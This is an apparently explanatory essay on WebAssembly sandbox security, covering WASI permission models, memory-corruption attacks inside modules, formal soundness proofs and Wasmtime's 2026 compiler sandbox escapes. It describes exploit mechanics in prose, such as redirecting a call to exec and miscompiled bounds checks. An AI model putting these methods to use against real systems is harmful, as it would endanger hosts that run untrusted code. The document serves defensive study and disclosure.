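In WASI 0.1, the host grants access to files through preopened directories. With Wasmtime, a widely used runtime, a user might type:

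```
wasmtime run --dir ./data report.wasm
```

Wasmtime opens the directory `data` before the module starts and gives the module a number that stands for the directory. To open a file, the module passes the host this number and a path inside the directory. The runtime accepts only numbers it has issued to that module, so guessing others doesn't work. The number works like one of Hardy's capabilities. Only the command shows which files the module can reach, since the module's import list shows just that it uses file functions.

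WASI 0.2, released in January 2024, introduced the component model. A component packages one or more modules with typed descriptions of the functions they import and export, so that programs written in different languages can exchange text, lists and records instead of bare numbers. Files, network connections and clocks are separate imports that anyone can read in the finished component. A "world" lists the imports and exports for one kind of program. Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3*, published by the group that develops Wasmtime, gives this simplified world for a web service:

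```
world service {
  import client;
  export handler;
}
```

A component built for this world can send web requests through `client` and answer incoming ones through `handler`. The full version adds clocks, random numbers and the standard input and output streams, but not files, so the component has no function for reading the user's documents.

WASI 0.3.0 followed on 11 June 2026. Its main addition is better support for operations that have to wait, such as reading from a slow connection, but it also changed how components get network access. Bytecode Alliance's *Migrating from WASI 0.2 to WASI 0.3* compares the functions for opening a connection, shown here without their results:

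```
// WASI 0.2
start-connect: func(network: borrow<network>, remote-address: ip-socket-address)
// WASI 0.3
connect: async func(remote-address: ip-socket-address)
```

In WASI 0.2, a component had to present a handle, an unforgeable token for a network. In version 0.3, it gives only the address, and the host grants network access to the component as a whole. The change made little difference in Wasmtime. According to a comment in its source code, the old handle was "just a placeholder" and the runtime checks all permissions in an object of its own.

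The change removes a possible defence against confused deputies. A component that fetches addresses supplied by strangers could have used one handle for the public internet and another for the company's internal network. Now requests to either network carry the same authority. WASI's design principles recommend using such component-wide grants sparingly. They also describe a remedy called interposition, in which the host places another component between the guest and the real network functions to filter the guest's requests.

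According to WASI.dev's *Releases*, WASI 0.3 was the current stable version by late November 2026, and Wasmtime 46 and later ran it by default. Most tools for building components still targeted 0.2, and many production systems used 0.1. Nobody had yet defined the last two phases of standardisation or the requirements for WASI 1.0. The Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0* explains that WASI 1.0 must also wait for version 1.0 of the component model, which requires implementations in at least two browser engines.

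### What an empty default saves

Java spread its permission checks through the standard library, where a missing one could go unnoticed. If a WebAssembly host does not supply a function that the module imports, the module fails to start, so the mistake is obvious. A reviewer also has a definite list of functions to examine.

WebAssembly can also separate a library from the program that uses it, which containers can't do within one process. The host can give each its own memory and imports. Firefox's developers have used WebAssembly this way to contain memory errors in some of the browser's libraries.

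Some of Java's difficulties return as the host interface grows. WASI has six groups of functions in its most advanced phase: clocks, random numbers, files, network sockets, command-line programs and web requests. Eight more proposals are one phase behind, including machine learning and graphics processors, and another 16 are two phases behind, including databases, USB devices and encryption. Java's library expanded in a similar way in version 1.1. A WASI host can leave out any group it doesn't need, but each one it includes adds trusted code that acts for the guest.

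Even the file functions are hard to implement safely. *Comparing Security and Efficiency of WebAssembly and Linux Containers in Kubernetes Cloud* (2024) warns that a careless implementation could follow a symbolic link (a file that points to another location) out of a granted directory. The Erlang runtime used to resolve a path and then open the file in a separate step, which left time for someone to swap the file. *Characterizing and Detecting WebAssembly Runtime Bugs* (2023) attributes 17.4% of the bugs in its collection to WASI implementations, although many of these were missing or incompatible features rather than security flaws.

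Libraries can also add permissions that a program doesn't need, as they did in Java. A language's standard library may import files and sockets for every program that uses it, even one that only does arithmetic. The import list then overstates what the program needs, and a host that refuses the extra imports can't run it. The component model's developers plan to add optional imports for this reason.

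A host may also need to control network access more finely than by allowing or blocking all of it. The developer badeend (2023) proposed Wasmtime options such as `--connect https://example.com/`, which would specify a protocol and a host. Such an option resembles a SocketPermission line in a Java policy file and has the same limit. As *Security model* points out, a module allowed to contact an address can send it anything the module has read from a granted directory.

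### How an attacker can take over a harmless module

An honest author can still write a buggy module. Rossberg and colleagues wrote that a buggy or malicious program can at worst "make a mess of the data in its own memory". Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel (2020), in *Everything Old is New Again*, showed how much harm this can do. A module's memory includes the arguments it passes to host functions, so an attacker who corrupts that memory can control what the module requests from the host.

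Many of these errors start in C or C++, which let a program write past the end of an array. The compiler puts arrays, text and many other values into linear memory, on a stack that the engine doesn't protect. Programs compiled for an ordinary processor have several defences that WebAssembly modules lacked in 2020:

| Defence in ordinary programs | How it helps |
|---|---|
| Stack canary, a secret value placed after an array | The program stops if an overflow has changed the value |
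| Guard pages, inaccessible areas between parts of memory | An overflow that reaches one crashes the program |
| Read-only memory | An attacker can't alter constants such as file names |
| Randomised memory layout | An attacker has to find out where the data are |

Lehmann and colleagues built three working attacks. The first targeted a web page that converted images using a version of the common image library libpng with a known flaw. A malicious image overflowed an array and replaced the HTML that the WebAssembly module was about to insert into the page. The module then passed the attacker's script to the browser's `document.write` function, and the browser ran it.

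The second target was a server program that recorded whether customers were happy. The attacker overwrote the number that selected a logging function so that it selected `exec`, which runs shell commands. The engine's type check allowed the call because both functions took one 32-bit integer and returned nothing. In the C++ source, one integer was a customer number and the other was the address of a command, but WebAssembly's types don't distinguish them.

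In the third attack, a program running in Wasmtime was supposed to append a fixed sentence to a fixed file. The attacker changed the sentence and the file name, and switched the mode from "append" to "overwrite". An ordinary compiled program would have kept all three in read-only memory. WASI would still have confined the damage to directories the host had granted the program access to.

In all of these attacks, the engine enforced its rules correctly and no module escaped. The harm came from functions the host supplied.

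Lehmann and colleagues analysed 26 programs, with 98,924 functions in total, to estimate how often an attacker would find something useful to overwrite. Nine of the programs came from deployed applications and 17 from a standard benchmark collection.

- One third of the functions stored data on the unprotected stack. If each function in a chain of ten nested calls independently has a 33% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or about 98%.
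- Nearly half the functions (49.2%) were possible targets of a redirected call. Almost all of these (48.1% of all functions) were reachable through a call that read its target directly from linear memory.
- WebAssembly's type check often left more choice than the defences of ordinary programs. For one program that processes XML, three such defences sorted the possible targets into between 260 and 1,534 groups, whereas WebAssembly's types produced only 77. The comparison is rough because it used different versions of the benchmark.

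These figures describe what an attacker could do after finding a memory error, not how many modules contain one. The sample was also small, but the 2025 study of 4,606 modules gives similar results. It found that 60.3% of the modules used the unprotected stack, and that in the modules it could analyse in more detail, 35.7% of functions did.

### What has changed since 2020

Compilers can now add stack canaries to WASI programs written in C. In *Securing Stack Smashing Protection in WebAssembly Applications* (Michaud, Pipereau and colleagues, 2024), the canaries detected 60% of stack overflows in a public collection of faulty programs. Modules for browsers had no such protection at the time.

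The canaries also had weaknesses. The program compares each canary with a reference copy, which the compiler had stored in linear memory, so in one common memory layout a long enough overflow could overwrite both with the same value. Their secret value also depends on random numbers from the host. When Michaud and colleagues blocked Linux's usual source of randomness, two of six runtimes supplied no random numbers, and the program silently used a predictable value. The researchers moved the reference copy to a WebAssembly global variable, which lies outside linear memory, and made the program stop if it could not get random numbers. *Defending Buffer Overflows in WebAssembly* (2026) describes how to add canaries to already compiled modules.

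The other defences are harder to add because they conflict with the design of linear memory. *WADE* (October 2026) still lists guard pages, read-only memory and randomised layouts as missing. *Cage* (2024) uses features of Arm processors to catch memory errors inside a module, but it requires an extension to WebAssembly and a processor that has those features.

A host can reduce the damage without waiting for these changes. Lehmann and colleagues advise developers to import only the functions that a module needs. The image converter, for example, didn't need `document.write`. The page could instead have supplied a function that accepted only image data and created the picture element. A malicious image could then have made the converter display the wrong picture, but not run a script.

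## What the soundness proofs for WebAssembly cover

None of the modules that Lehmann and colleagues attacked broke WebAssembly's own rules. We would expect this of any module that passes validation because WebAssembly is type sound, which means that a valid module never reaches a state for which the language's rules define no next step. Researchers have proved this with proof assistants such as Coq, which was also used for RockSalt's proof, and they found errors in the draft standard while doing so.

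### Progress and preservation

The standard describes a running program as a configuration with three parts, *S*; *F*; *e*. The store *S* holds everything that modules have created, such as functions, memories and global variables. The frame *F* holds the current function's local variables and records which parts of the store it may use. The list *e* contains the remaining instructions. Reduction rules, written with the arrow ↪, turn one configuration into the next. Typing rules predict the types of the values that a configuration will leave on the stack, and ⊢ *S*; *F*; *e* : *t* means that the configuration is well typed, with predicted types *t*.

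Watt, Rao and colleagues, in *Two Mechanisations of WebAssembly 1.0*, state soundness as two theorems, given here in slightly simplified notation:

- Preservation: if ⊢ *S*; *F*; *e* : *t* and *S*; *F*; *e* ↪ *S*′; *F*′; *e*′, then ⊢ *S*′; *F*′; *e*′ : *t* and *S* ≼ *S*′. In words, a step never changes the predicted types.
- Progress: if ⊢ *S*; *F*; *e* : *t*, then either *e* is terminal or there is a configuration *S*′; *F*′; *e*′ with *S*; *F*; *e* ↪ *S*′; *F*′; *e*′. In words, a well-typed program that hasn't finished can always take another step.

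A list of instructions is terminal if it consists only of values or of a single trap, the error that ends a program. The symbol ≼ means the store has changed only in permitted ways. As Rao (2025) explains in *Designing and Maintaining an Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation*, a step can add to the store, but it can't shrink a memory, change a global variable's type or give an immutable one a new value.

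A program of three instructions shows how the theorems work:

```
i32.const 3
i32.const 4
i32.add
```

The validator reads it once and keeps track of types only.

| Instruction | Takes from the stack | Leaves on the stack | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `i32.const 3` | nothing | i32 | i32 |
| `i32.const 4` | nothing | i32 | i32, i32 |
| `i32.add` | i32, i32 | i32 | i32 |

It accepts the program and predicts one 32-bit integer, without having added anything. When the program runs, the standard treats constants at the front of the list as values already on the stack, so a single reduction does all the work:

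```
(i32.const 3) (i32.const 4) i32.add  ↪  (i32.const 7)
```

Before this step, the program is well typed and not yet terminal, so the progress theorem guarantees that some rule applies. The preservation theorem guarantees that the result still has type i32, as `i32.const 7` does.

If someone deletes the first line, `i32.add` has only one number to add. No rule covers that case, so the program is stuck. A real processor would continue and add whatever bits were where the second number should have been, which is why the validator rejects such a program.

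The progress theorem supplies a next step, the preservation theorem ensures that the result is well typed, and progress then applies again. A valid program therefore ends with values of the predicted types, ends with a trap, or runs forever. Since version 3.0 introduced exceptions, it can also end with an uncaught exception. *Soundness*, an appendix to the WebAssembly standard, states the two consequences that a sandbox needs, which are that a program reads and writes only its own variables, tables and linear memory, and that no valid program has undefined behaviour.

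Neither theorem guarantees that `i32.add` returns the correct sum. If the standard had defined it as subtraction, the language would be just as sound, because the result would still be a 32-bit integer.

### Errors in the draft standard

WebAssembly's designers stated in 2017 that its type system was sound, but *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification* (Watt, 2018) reports that nobody had made a proof available. Watt wrote the language's rules and a full proof in the proof assistant Isabelle, using about 11,000 lines, of which some 700 were the specification. Isabelle checks the proof, so a sceptical reader mainly has to compare those 700 lines with the official rules. Watt kept the two close enough to compare line by line, which was feasible because WebAssembly had only 171 instructions, all variants of 28 basic operations.

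The proof attempt exposed several errors in the draft, and some of them made the type system unsound. Watt describes three:

- A trap is supposed to pass outwards through all enclosing blocks and function calls until it ends the program. The draft's rules could leave it stuck partway, which violates progress. Watt sent the standard's authors a counterexample and a repair, which they adopted.
- A typing rule accepted a `return` instruction outside any function, where there is nothing to return from. The authors had meant validation to reject such programs. Finding the right correction took longer, and Watt modelled several candidates before the group changed how the rules track function calls.
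- The draft listed conditions that host functions had to respect so as not to damage the program's state. The list was too weak. A host function could obey all of it and still make a well-typed program crash. The authors rewrote that part of the specification completely.

Watt's project found several important errors in the draft, even though it already came with formal rules and the working group included representatives from Google, Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla. Watt says the project could not have discovered these errors without attempting a proof of this depth. The third error is the most relevant to sandboxing, because it shows that soundness depends on the host's behaviour as well as the guest's. Watt's theorem assumes that host functions may overwrite the guest's memory freely but do not change the function table or the list of global variables. Every program Watt had come across met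 this restriction.

Watt also wrote a type checker and an interpreter (a program that executes WebAssembly without compiling it) and proved that both follow the specification. The interpreter passed all the official tests of the core language. To compare it with several major engines, Watt generated random C programs with a tool called CSmith, turned them into WebAssembly with the help of the Binaryen tools, and checked whether each engine produced the same result as the interpreter. The comparison revealed no errors in the engines, but it did reveal a bug that made Binaryen crash.

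That is reassuring about ordinary programs but weak evidence about hostile ones, because an attacker can write a module by hand that no compiler would produce. RockSalt's earlier tests with compiled programs had the same limitation.

### From the draft to the finished standard

Watt's interpreter used three unproven parts of the official reference interpreter: the code that reads a module's file, the arithmetic, and instantiation, in which an engine connects a module's imports and sets up its memory. After the World Wide Web Consortium published WebAssembly 1.0 in 2019, Watt and colleagues filled some of these gaps with two new versions, WasmCert-Isabelle and WasmCert-Coq. The table shows the state of both versions when the researchers described them in 2021.

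| | Watt (2018) | WasmCert-Isabelle | WasmCert-Coq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of soundness | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reading the binary file | No | No | Yes |
| Arithmetic | No | No | Yes |
| Instantiation | No | Yes, with a proved implementation | Yes, but without a proof of the implementation |

Instantiation was awkward because the standard defines it circularly. The new store depends on the starting values of the module's global variables, which the rules compute in the new store. An engine can avoid the circularity because a starting value may refer only to imported variables, which already exist. Watt and colleagues wrote a procedure that computes the starting values first and proved in Isabelle that it agrees with the standard's definition. The resulting interpreter passed about 17,810 official tests.

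Having soundness proofs in both Isabelle and Coq protects against a bug in either proof assistant. It protects less against a misreading of the standard, because the Coq version closely follows the structure of the Isabelle one and the same people worked on both.

A verified interpreter can also help find bugs in unverified engines. Testers generate modules automatically, run each one in both the interpreter and the engine, and investigate any difference in the results. The interpreter is the test oracle, meaning that its result counts as correct. Wasmtime's developers had tried this with the official reference interpreter but gave up because it was too slow. In 2023 Watt and three co-authors presented WasmRef-Isabelle, a faster interpreter with a proof that it follows WasmCert's rules, and Wasmtime adopted it for its automatic tests. The proof makes the oracle trustworthy, but the method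 still finds only the engine bugs that a generated module triggers.

### Proofs about particular modules

Type soundness holds for every valid module, so it can't specify what a particular module should do. Iris-Wasm, published by Rao and others in 2023, is a logic for proving that a module meets its own specification. It builds on WasmCert-Coq and on Iris, a general framework for reasoning about programs that share memory.

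Suppose a module keeps a customer's balance in a global variable that it doesn't export, and calls a function imported from an untrusted module. The first module's author wants to prove that the call leaves the balance unchanged. Type soundness ensures only that the variable still holds an integer. With the program logic Iris-Wasm, the author can describe what each module owns and what its functions require and guarantee, then prove facts about one module without seeing the code of the others. Rao's examples include a module that offers a stack to other modules, and a proof that a module stays safe while it calls an unknown imported function. The logic also covers instantiation and calls between WebAssembly and a small model of its host.

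A proof that a module behaves as intended comes much closer than a soundness proof to what the owner of a sandbox wants to know. But someone must write down the intended behaviour of each module and prove separately that the module follows it, whereas soundness holds for every module that passes validation.

### Keeping up with a growing language

Rao points out that many formal models of programming languages are never updated after publication. WebAssembly 2.0, essentially finished in 2022, added vector instructions (which process several numbers at once), functions with several results, and simple references. Rao extended WasmCert-Coq to version 2.0 and, while doing so, found and helped correct further errors in the specification.

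Rao also tried to reduce the work needed at each update. A proof of progress can serve as an interpreter if it contains a method for finding the next step. *Progressful Interpreters for Efficient WebAssembly Mechanisation* reports that this works for all of version 1.0 but produces an inefficient interpreter. Rao therefore wrote an interpreter that contains the proof instead, so that writing it also establishes its correctness and the progress theorem.

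Much of the remaining work was restating the same rules in different forms. A proposal to add a feature to the standard needs formal rules, a prose description, code for the reference interpreter and a set of tests (Rao, Rossberg and colleagues, 2023). People wrote the rules and the prose separately by hand, and the proof's maintainers then translated the rules again for their proof assistant, so any of these versions could differ from the others.

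SpecTec is a language for writing the standard's rules once. A program then generates the formulas, the prose and definitions for Coq (now called Rocq) from that source. WebAssembly's community group voted to adopt SpecTec in March 2025. *SpecTec has been adopted* (Rossberg, 2025) reports that the tool can also execute the rules, and that they pass all the official tests that apply. SpecTec's developers found numerous bugs in the handwritten prose while building it. When Rossberg wrote, the tool still relied on the reference interpreter to read and validate modules, so the tests confirmed only the rules for execution. The sections on basic arithmetic and the text format were also still handwritten.

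Version 3.0 of the WebAssembly specification, which Rossberg (2025) announced in September, is the first edition produced with SpecTec. Its additions are large, and the proofs cover only some of them.

| Part of the standard | Computer-checked proof of soundness |
|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | In Isabelle and Coq, and from SpecTec's generated definitions |
| Version 2.0 | In Coq, and from SpecTec's generated definitions |
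| Tail calls, which end the calling function and so save stack space (3.0) | Included in WasmCert's Coq version |
| Subtyping for the richer references (3.0) | Included in WasmCert's Coq version |
| Garbage-collected objects, exceptions, 64-bit addresses, several memories in one module, relaxed vector instructions (3.0) | Neither project reports one |

The WasmCert entries come from a talk by Rao in June 2025, which *Utilising and Scaling the WebAssembly Semantics* (Ahmed, Rossberg and colleagues, 2025) summarises. The SpecTec entries come from researchers at Imperial College London, who build the translation into Rocq and list proofs only for versions 1.0 and 2.0. Nobody appears to have checked the soundness of version 3.0 as a whole by computer, but most major browsers were already shipping it when Rossberg announced it, so its users rely on features without that check.

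The gap matters more than it would have in 2019, because version 3.0 relies more on the type system. Before, a call to a function chosen at run time always included a check of the function's type. With the new typed references, an engine can omit that check because validation has already established the type. A flaw in the typing rules could then let a guest call a function with the wrong kind of argument, and no later check would stop it. The rules are also harder to get right. Types can now refer to themselves, as when each item in a list refers to the next, and WebAssembly's *Type Soundness* needs an extra component in the typing rules to handle them.

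Threads are a further difficulty. The theorems above describe one sequence of steps, whereas threads can read and write the same data at the same time. Raad, Kokologiannakis and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Account of the Wasm 3.0 Concurrency Model*, examine what would happen if threads could share the new garbage-collected objects, which version 3.0 forbids. They consider two threads and two shared fields, *x* and *y*, that both start at 0:

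1. The first thread reads *x* and writes the value it found to *y*.
2. The second thread reads *y* and writes the value it found to *x*.

WebAssembly's existing rules for shared memory are so permissive that two threads may each read 42 from the other, even though nothing in the program produces that value. In linear memory this can't violate the type system, because any bytes form a valid integer. In an object whose fields hold references, however, an arbitrary value could pass for a reference, which would break type safety. Raad and colleagues propose stricter rules and prove that the planned translations to x86 and Arm processors respect them. They worked with members of the standards group, which has not yet adopted the rules.

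### What soundness leaves out

Even a complete proof for version 3.0 would leave several ways for a guest to do harm.

Engines usually compile a module and run the resulting machine code rather than applying the standard's reduction rules one by one. The theorem doesn't cover that machine code, so a bug in the compiler or the runtime can still let a valid module read outside its memory. In a talk that Ahmed and colleagues summarise, the engineer Chris Fallin called WebAssembly's guarantees "only as strong as the compiler's". RockSalt's theorem did cover real x86 instructions, but only a small part of them. To help close this gap for WebAssembly, Fallin and others verify the rules by which Wasmtime's compiler chooses machine instructions, and *SafeJIT* (2026) describes an engine with a just-in-time compiler whose proof extends down to a formal model of the processor.

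The theorem also covers very little of what host functions do. The standard lets them behave in any way that keeps the store valid. The user's files aren't in the store, so a host function that deletes them all meets every condition, including those rewritten after Watt's discovery.

Time and memory are missing because the theorem concerns what kind of state comes next, not how many states there are. This program is valid:

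```
loop
  br 0
end
```

A loop that jumps back to its own beginning forever satisfies progress, because it always has a next step. Store extension likewise allows a memory to grow. The standard lets a request for more memory fail and requires engines to limit the depth of function calls, but a host that wants to stop a guest from using too much time or memory has to set those limits itself.

The soundness theorem does not cover side channels, because a configuration contains no clock or cache. Spectre exploits the traces of instructions that the processor runs speculatively, and under the formal rules those instructions never run.

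A module can also leak a secret by simply copying it into a result. The type system does not distinguish a password from a harmless number if both are 32-bit integers. *Wanilla* (2025) presents a separate analysis for this problem, which attaches a label to each value. The sum of two numbers gets the combined label of both, and if the program branches on a secret, the analysis also labels what the program does as a result. It can then show that secret inputs do not influence public outputs under the formal rules, which here exclude timing.

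Errors inside the guest's own memory don't violate soundness either. Any four bytes of linear memory form a valid i32, and the type system doesn't track where a C program's arrays begin and end. When the malicious image overflowed an array in Lehmann and colleagues' first attack, each write went to a location the module was allowed to use. Version 3.0 helps somewhat by letting a single module have several memories. Rossberg suggests using them to keep private data separate, which would put it out of reach of an overflow in another memory. A compiler or programmer still has to decide which data to put in each memory.

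Finally, the soundness proofs don't cover whether the imports suit the task. During instantiation, the engine checks only that each supplied function has the type the module declares. The host finds the functions, a step Rao describes as outside the scope of the specification. The image converter didn't need `document.write`, but that function would have passed the check in any engine.

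## Wasmtime's sandbox escapes of April 2026

On 9 April 2026, Wasmtime's developers released fixes for 12 security flaws. Two were critical errors in its compilers that could let a valid WebAssembly module read and write the host's memory. One of these was in a set of compiler rules that researchers had formally verified. The developers had found 11 of the 12 flaws with language models.

### Wasmtime's compilers and safeguards

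Wasmtime has two main compilers. Cranelift, the default, optimises the code it generates, while Winch is newer and simpler. Both insert the checks that confine a module to its own memory. A miscompilation is a compiler error that makes the machine code behave differently from the source program. VanHattum, Pardeshi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lightweight, Modular Verification for WebAssembly-to-Native Instruction Selection* that cloud services can run different users' modules in one process to start them faster. A single miscompilation could then let one user's module steal another's data.

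The host must trust a lot of code. *Constant-Time Wasmtime, for Real This Time* (2023) counted about 750,000 lines in Wasmtime and Cranelift together.

Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) describes the precautions the developers were already taking. They write Wasmtime in Rust and separately test the code where they have to turn off Rust's protections against memory errors. They audit the outside libraries they use and run fuzzers, programs that feed the software large numbers of generated inputs and check for failures. Researchers had also verified many of the rules Cranelift uses to choose machine instructions.

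### A three-week search with language models

Wasmtime developers from Mozilla, the University of California San Diego, Akamai and F5 built a system of several AI agents to look for flaws. The agents concentrated on the two compilers and on the parts of the runtime without Rust's full protection. The system tried to confirm each suspected flaw by producing a working exploit or test. The search lasted three weeks, slowing after the first week and finding nothing new after the second. A user had reported the twelfth flaw, a minor one, after running into it in ordinary use.

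The release contained three times as many advisories as Wasmtime had published in all of 2025, and it doubled the number of critical ones in the project's history. The 11 flaws from the search fall into these groups:

| Component | Flaws | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|
| Winch | 4 | A guest reaches memory outside its sandbox (critical) |
| Cranelift | 2 | A guest reaches memory outside its sandbox (critical) |
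| Conversion of text passed between components | 3 | The host reads or writes outside the guest's memory (moderate) |
| Conversion of another type of value between components | 1 | The host crashes (moderate) |
| Reuse of memory for successive modules | 1 | A module reads data left by an earlier one (low) |

Components written in different languages may store text in different formats, so Wasmtime converts text passed between them. In one of the three flaws, Wasmtime wrote the converted text to an address supplied by the receiving component without checking that address. A hostile component could supply an address outside its own memory, which made the host a confused deputy. With default settings, the write would only have crashed the host. The fuzzers had tested this code only with valid text, and the developers think better fuzzing could have found all three flaws.

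They are less sure about the critical ones. Both affected 64-bit ARM processors, where nobody was continuously fuzzing the compilers because the Google fuzzing service that Wasmtime uses has no ARM machines. Neither affected Cranelift on x86-64, historically the most common choice in production.

### Checking one address and using another

OSV's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026) describes the critical flaw in Cranelift. Before a module reads memory, the compiled code may calculate the address and check that it lies inside the module's memory. Here the code calculated the address once for the check and again for the read, and the two results could differ. A module could therefore pass the check with a harmless address and then read or write elsewhere in the host's memory.

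An ARM processor can shift an index, add it to a base address and read from the result in a single instruction, but only for certain shifts. Cranelift's test for a suitable shift used the wrong mask, so the compiler sometimes used the instruction for shifts it doesn't support. FBJS had also checked one value and used another, but there the attacker supplied an object that returned different values on different reads. In Wasmtime, the compiler turned one calculation in the guest's program into two that gave different results.

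Two conditions had to hold for a guest to exploit the flaw:

- The module used a memory with 64-bit addresses, which Wasmtime allows by default.
- The host had switched off Wasmtime's protection against Spectre. This protection makes Cranelift generate a different kind of load, without the error.

The Spectre protection is on by default, so Julia's *Wasmtime* lists it among the conditions that keep a host safe. But Wasmtime also normally uses the processor's memory faults to stop stray accesses, and turning off this separate feature turns off the Spectre protection too. An administrator could therefore disable the protection unintentionally.

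The critical flaw in Winch affected only hosts that had chosen Winch over the default compiler. According to the explanation reproduced in stack.watch's *Wasmtime Bytecodealliance Wasmtime*, Winch kept 32-bit memory offsets in 64-bit registers and assumed that the upper half was always zero. When it wasn't, a module could reach about 4 gigabytes past the start of its memory, and variants of the attack might have reached any address in the host process. The flaw dated from Wasmtime 25.

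Wasmtime's default settings therefore protected hosts from both critical flaws, which limited the practical danger. But hosts with other settings had relied on the same guarantee that a guest could not access memory outside its own.

### What verifying a compiler's rules involves

Cranelift first translates a module into an intermediate language and later replaces each operation with machine instructions. According to *CLIR* (2026), it supports four processor families, and its developers write a separate set of replacement rules for each. A simple rule for addition, slightly shortened, looks like this:

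```
(rule (lower (iadd ty x y))
      (isa_add ty x y))
```

The first line matches an addition of `x` and `y` in the intermediate language, and the second produces the processor's add instruction. Programmers tend to make mistakes in the more complicated rules, which combine several operations into one fast instruction.

VanHattum and colleagues built Crocus, a tool that checks such rules. The developers annotate each term with a description of what it computes. For each rule, an automatic solver then looks for inputs to which the rule applies but for which the machine instructions give the wrong result. If no such inputs exist, the rule is correct for every input; otherwise, the developers get a concrete example of the error.

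The researchers tried Crocus on a known sandbox escape from 2023, which involved a similar shortcut on x86-64. The faulty rule shifted a 32-bit number to the left but kept the bits that should have dropped off the end. Crocus found this example in under a second, here converted to decimal:

| Step | Correct calculation | Faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the index | 3,489,663,264 | 3,489,663,264 |
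| Shift left by two bits (multiply by 4) | 13,958,653,056 | 13,958,653,056 |
| Keep only the lowest 32 bits | 1,073,751,168 | Step missing |
| Add the offset 817,905,920 | 1,891,657,088 | 14,776,558,976 |

The correct address is within the 8 gigabytes that an engine reserves for a module with 32-bit addresses, but the faulty one is well beyond them, where another module's data may lie. Wasmtime's developers had fixed the flaw by deleting the rule. Crocus then found the same mistake in a related rule, where the developers had missed it even when re-examining this part of the compiler. No program could trigger that second error at the time.

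Crocus covered 98 rules, mainly for integer arithmetic on ARM. The solver timed out on some versions of ten of them, which involved operations such as multiplication and division. Of the 253 rules that Cranelift used to compile WebAssembly's official tests, Crocus had verified 50.

Crocus also relied on people to describe the terms correctly. *Scaling Instruction-Selection Verification against Authoritative ISA Semantics* (McLoughlin, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a bug in signed division that Crocus had missed. An 8-bit signed integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so dividing −128 by −1 should stop the program. Cranelift tested for −128 by subtracting 1 and checking for an overflow, but it subtracted in 32 bits, where −129 fits. Crocus used a handwritten description of this test and didn't check the instructions behind it. WebAssembly has no 8-bit integers, so the bug didn't threaten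 its sandbox, but other programs compiled with Cranelift could get wrong results.

McLoughlin and colleagues' tool, Arrival, follows a chain of rules from the intermediate language to the final instructions. It derives 93% of its descriptions of machine instructions from Arm's own specifications, and it can handle memory access and floating-point numbers. The ARM rules allow over 487 million combinations, too many to follow individually, so the researchers split the chains at selected points and described what should be true there. Arrival verified 10,807 paths, covering nearly everything needed to compile WebAssembly 1.0 for ARM. It could check 97.8% of the paths it was meant to cover within 11 minutes, fast enough to run after every change to the compiler.

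### A proof about an older compiler

The critical flaw entered Cranelift's rules in Wasmtime 32, but nobody had updated the formal model to match. Once the developers updated it, the verifier reported the same bug the language models had found. Verification could therefore have caught the flaw before release. The existing proofs were still valid, but they covered rules Wasmtime no longer used. Rao had described the same neglect in formal models of programming languages, and a compiler changes much more often than a language standard.

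The usual remedy is to run the verifier automatically on every proposed change. VanHattum's team did this on its own copy of Wasmtime, and Bytecode Alliance's *Stream* (2024) records a proposal to move the work into the main project. In January 2026, the Cranelift developer Chris Fallin wrote in *Stream* (2026) that the Arrival team hoped to do the same "soon-ish". After the April flaws, Wasmtime's developers promised to speed this up and to verify every change to the rules. No later announcement appears to confirm that they have.

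They also decided to require a search with language models before any new feature receives their highest level of support. Unlike a verifier, a language model needs no up-to-date formal model, but it can't show that a rule is correct for every input.

### Checking the output or proving the compiler

A host can avoid trusting the compiler by checking the machine code it produces, as Native Client did. *VeriWasm* (Johnson et al., 2021) applied this idea to WebAssembly. It analyses a compiled module and tries to prove that every memory access stays within the areas the module may use and that every jump goes to a permitted target. Because it checks the compiler's output, it can catch errors introduced at any stage of compilation.

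UCSD CNS's slides, *Building a Safety Verifier for WASM* (2020), report that VeriWasm verified 101 programs from Fastly's cloud service and rediscovered bugs in other sandboxes. VeriWasm's researchers used Coq to verify its method. The tool checked about ten functions a second, and the median Fastly program took six and a half minutes. Native Client's validator was far faster because it could recognise masked jumps by their form, whereas VeriWasm has to work out from optimised code which values a register could hold. A cloud service can verify a module once before using it, but someone opening a web page won't wait several minutes.

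VeriWasm was also tied to one compiler, Lucet, and limited how that compiler could generate code, so a new optimisation could make the checker reject a safe program. Fallin proposed a related method for Cranelift. The compiler would label each memory access with the memory it may use, and a checker would compare the final instructions with these labels, so it would not have to reconstruct this information.

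Another approach is to prove the compiler correct. VanHattum and colleagues describe one such compiler, vWasm, from 2022, which has been proved to generate x86-64 code that always stays in the sandbox. The proof covers every module, so a host doesn't have to check each one. But vWasm doesn't optimise, and VanHattum and colleagues note that proving a whole compiler usually takes experts years and rules out serious optimisation. Services that choose WebAssembly for its speed are unlikely to accept a compiler that doesn't optimise. Verifying Cranelift's rules lets them keep a fast compiler, but leaves its other stages unproved.

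### Flaws reported since April

By 13 November 2026, stack.watch listed 62 Wasmtime vulnerabilities for the year, compared with three for 2025. The increase probably reflects how hard people were looking more than the quality of the code. The listing doesn't show how many of the flaws were found by language models. New features also contributed to the increase. More than a dozen flaws affected only version 46 and later, which run WASI 0.3 by default, and most of these were in WASI or the component model.

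These are among the more serious or instructive flaws, with the dates on which the listings published them:

| Date | Component | What a guest could do | Severity (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | WASI files | Empty a file that it had permission only to read | 7.5 |
| 22 October | WASI files | Leave its directory through a link with a trailing slash | 8.8 |
| 22 October | Asynchronous calls between components | Overwrite part of the host's stack | 9.4 |
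| 23 October | Cranelift | Make the compiler confuse one value with another | 9.9 |
| 23 October | Cranelift on ARM | Jump to arbitrary code by using a huge table of jump targets | 9.9 |
| 13 November | WASI sockets | Send data to an address from which it could only receive | 5.3 |
| 4 December | Cranelift | Make jump distances overflow | 9.8 |

The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) covers the two Cranelift flaws from October. OffSeq's *Cranelift* (2026) lists the December flaw, which the developers fixed in version 51.0.1.

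The flaws in the jump table and the asynchronous calls were already present in April, when the language models had stopped finding new flaws. The lack of new findings was therefore weak evidence that the code was safe.
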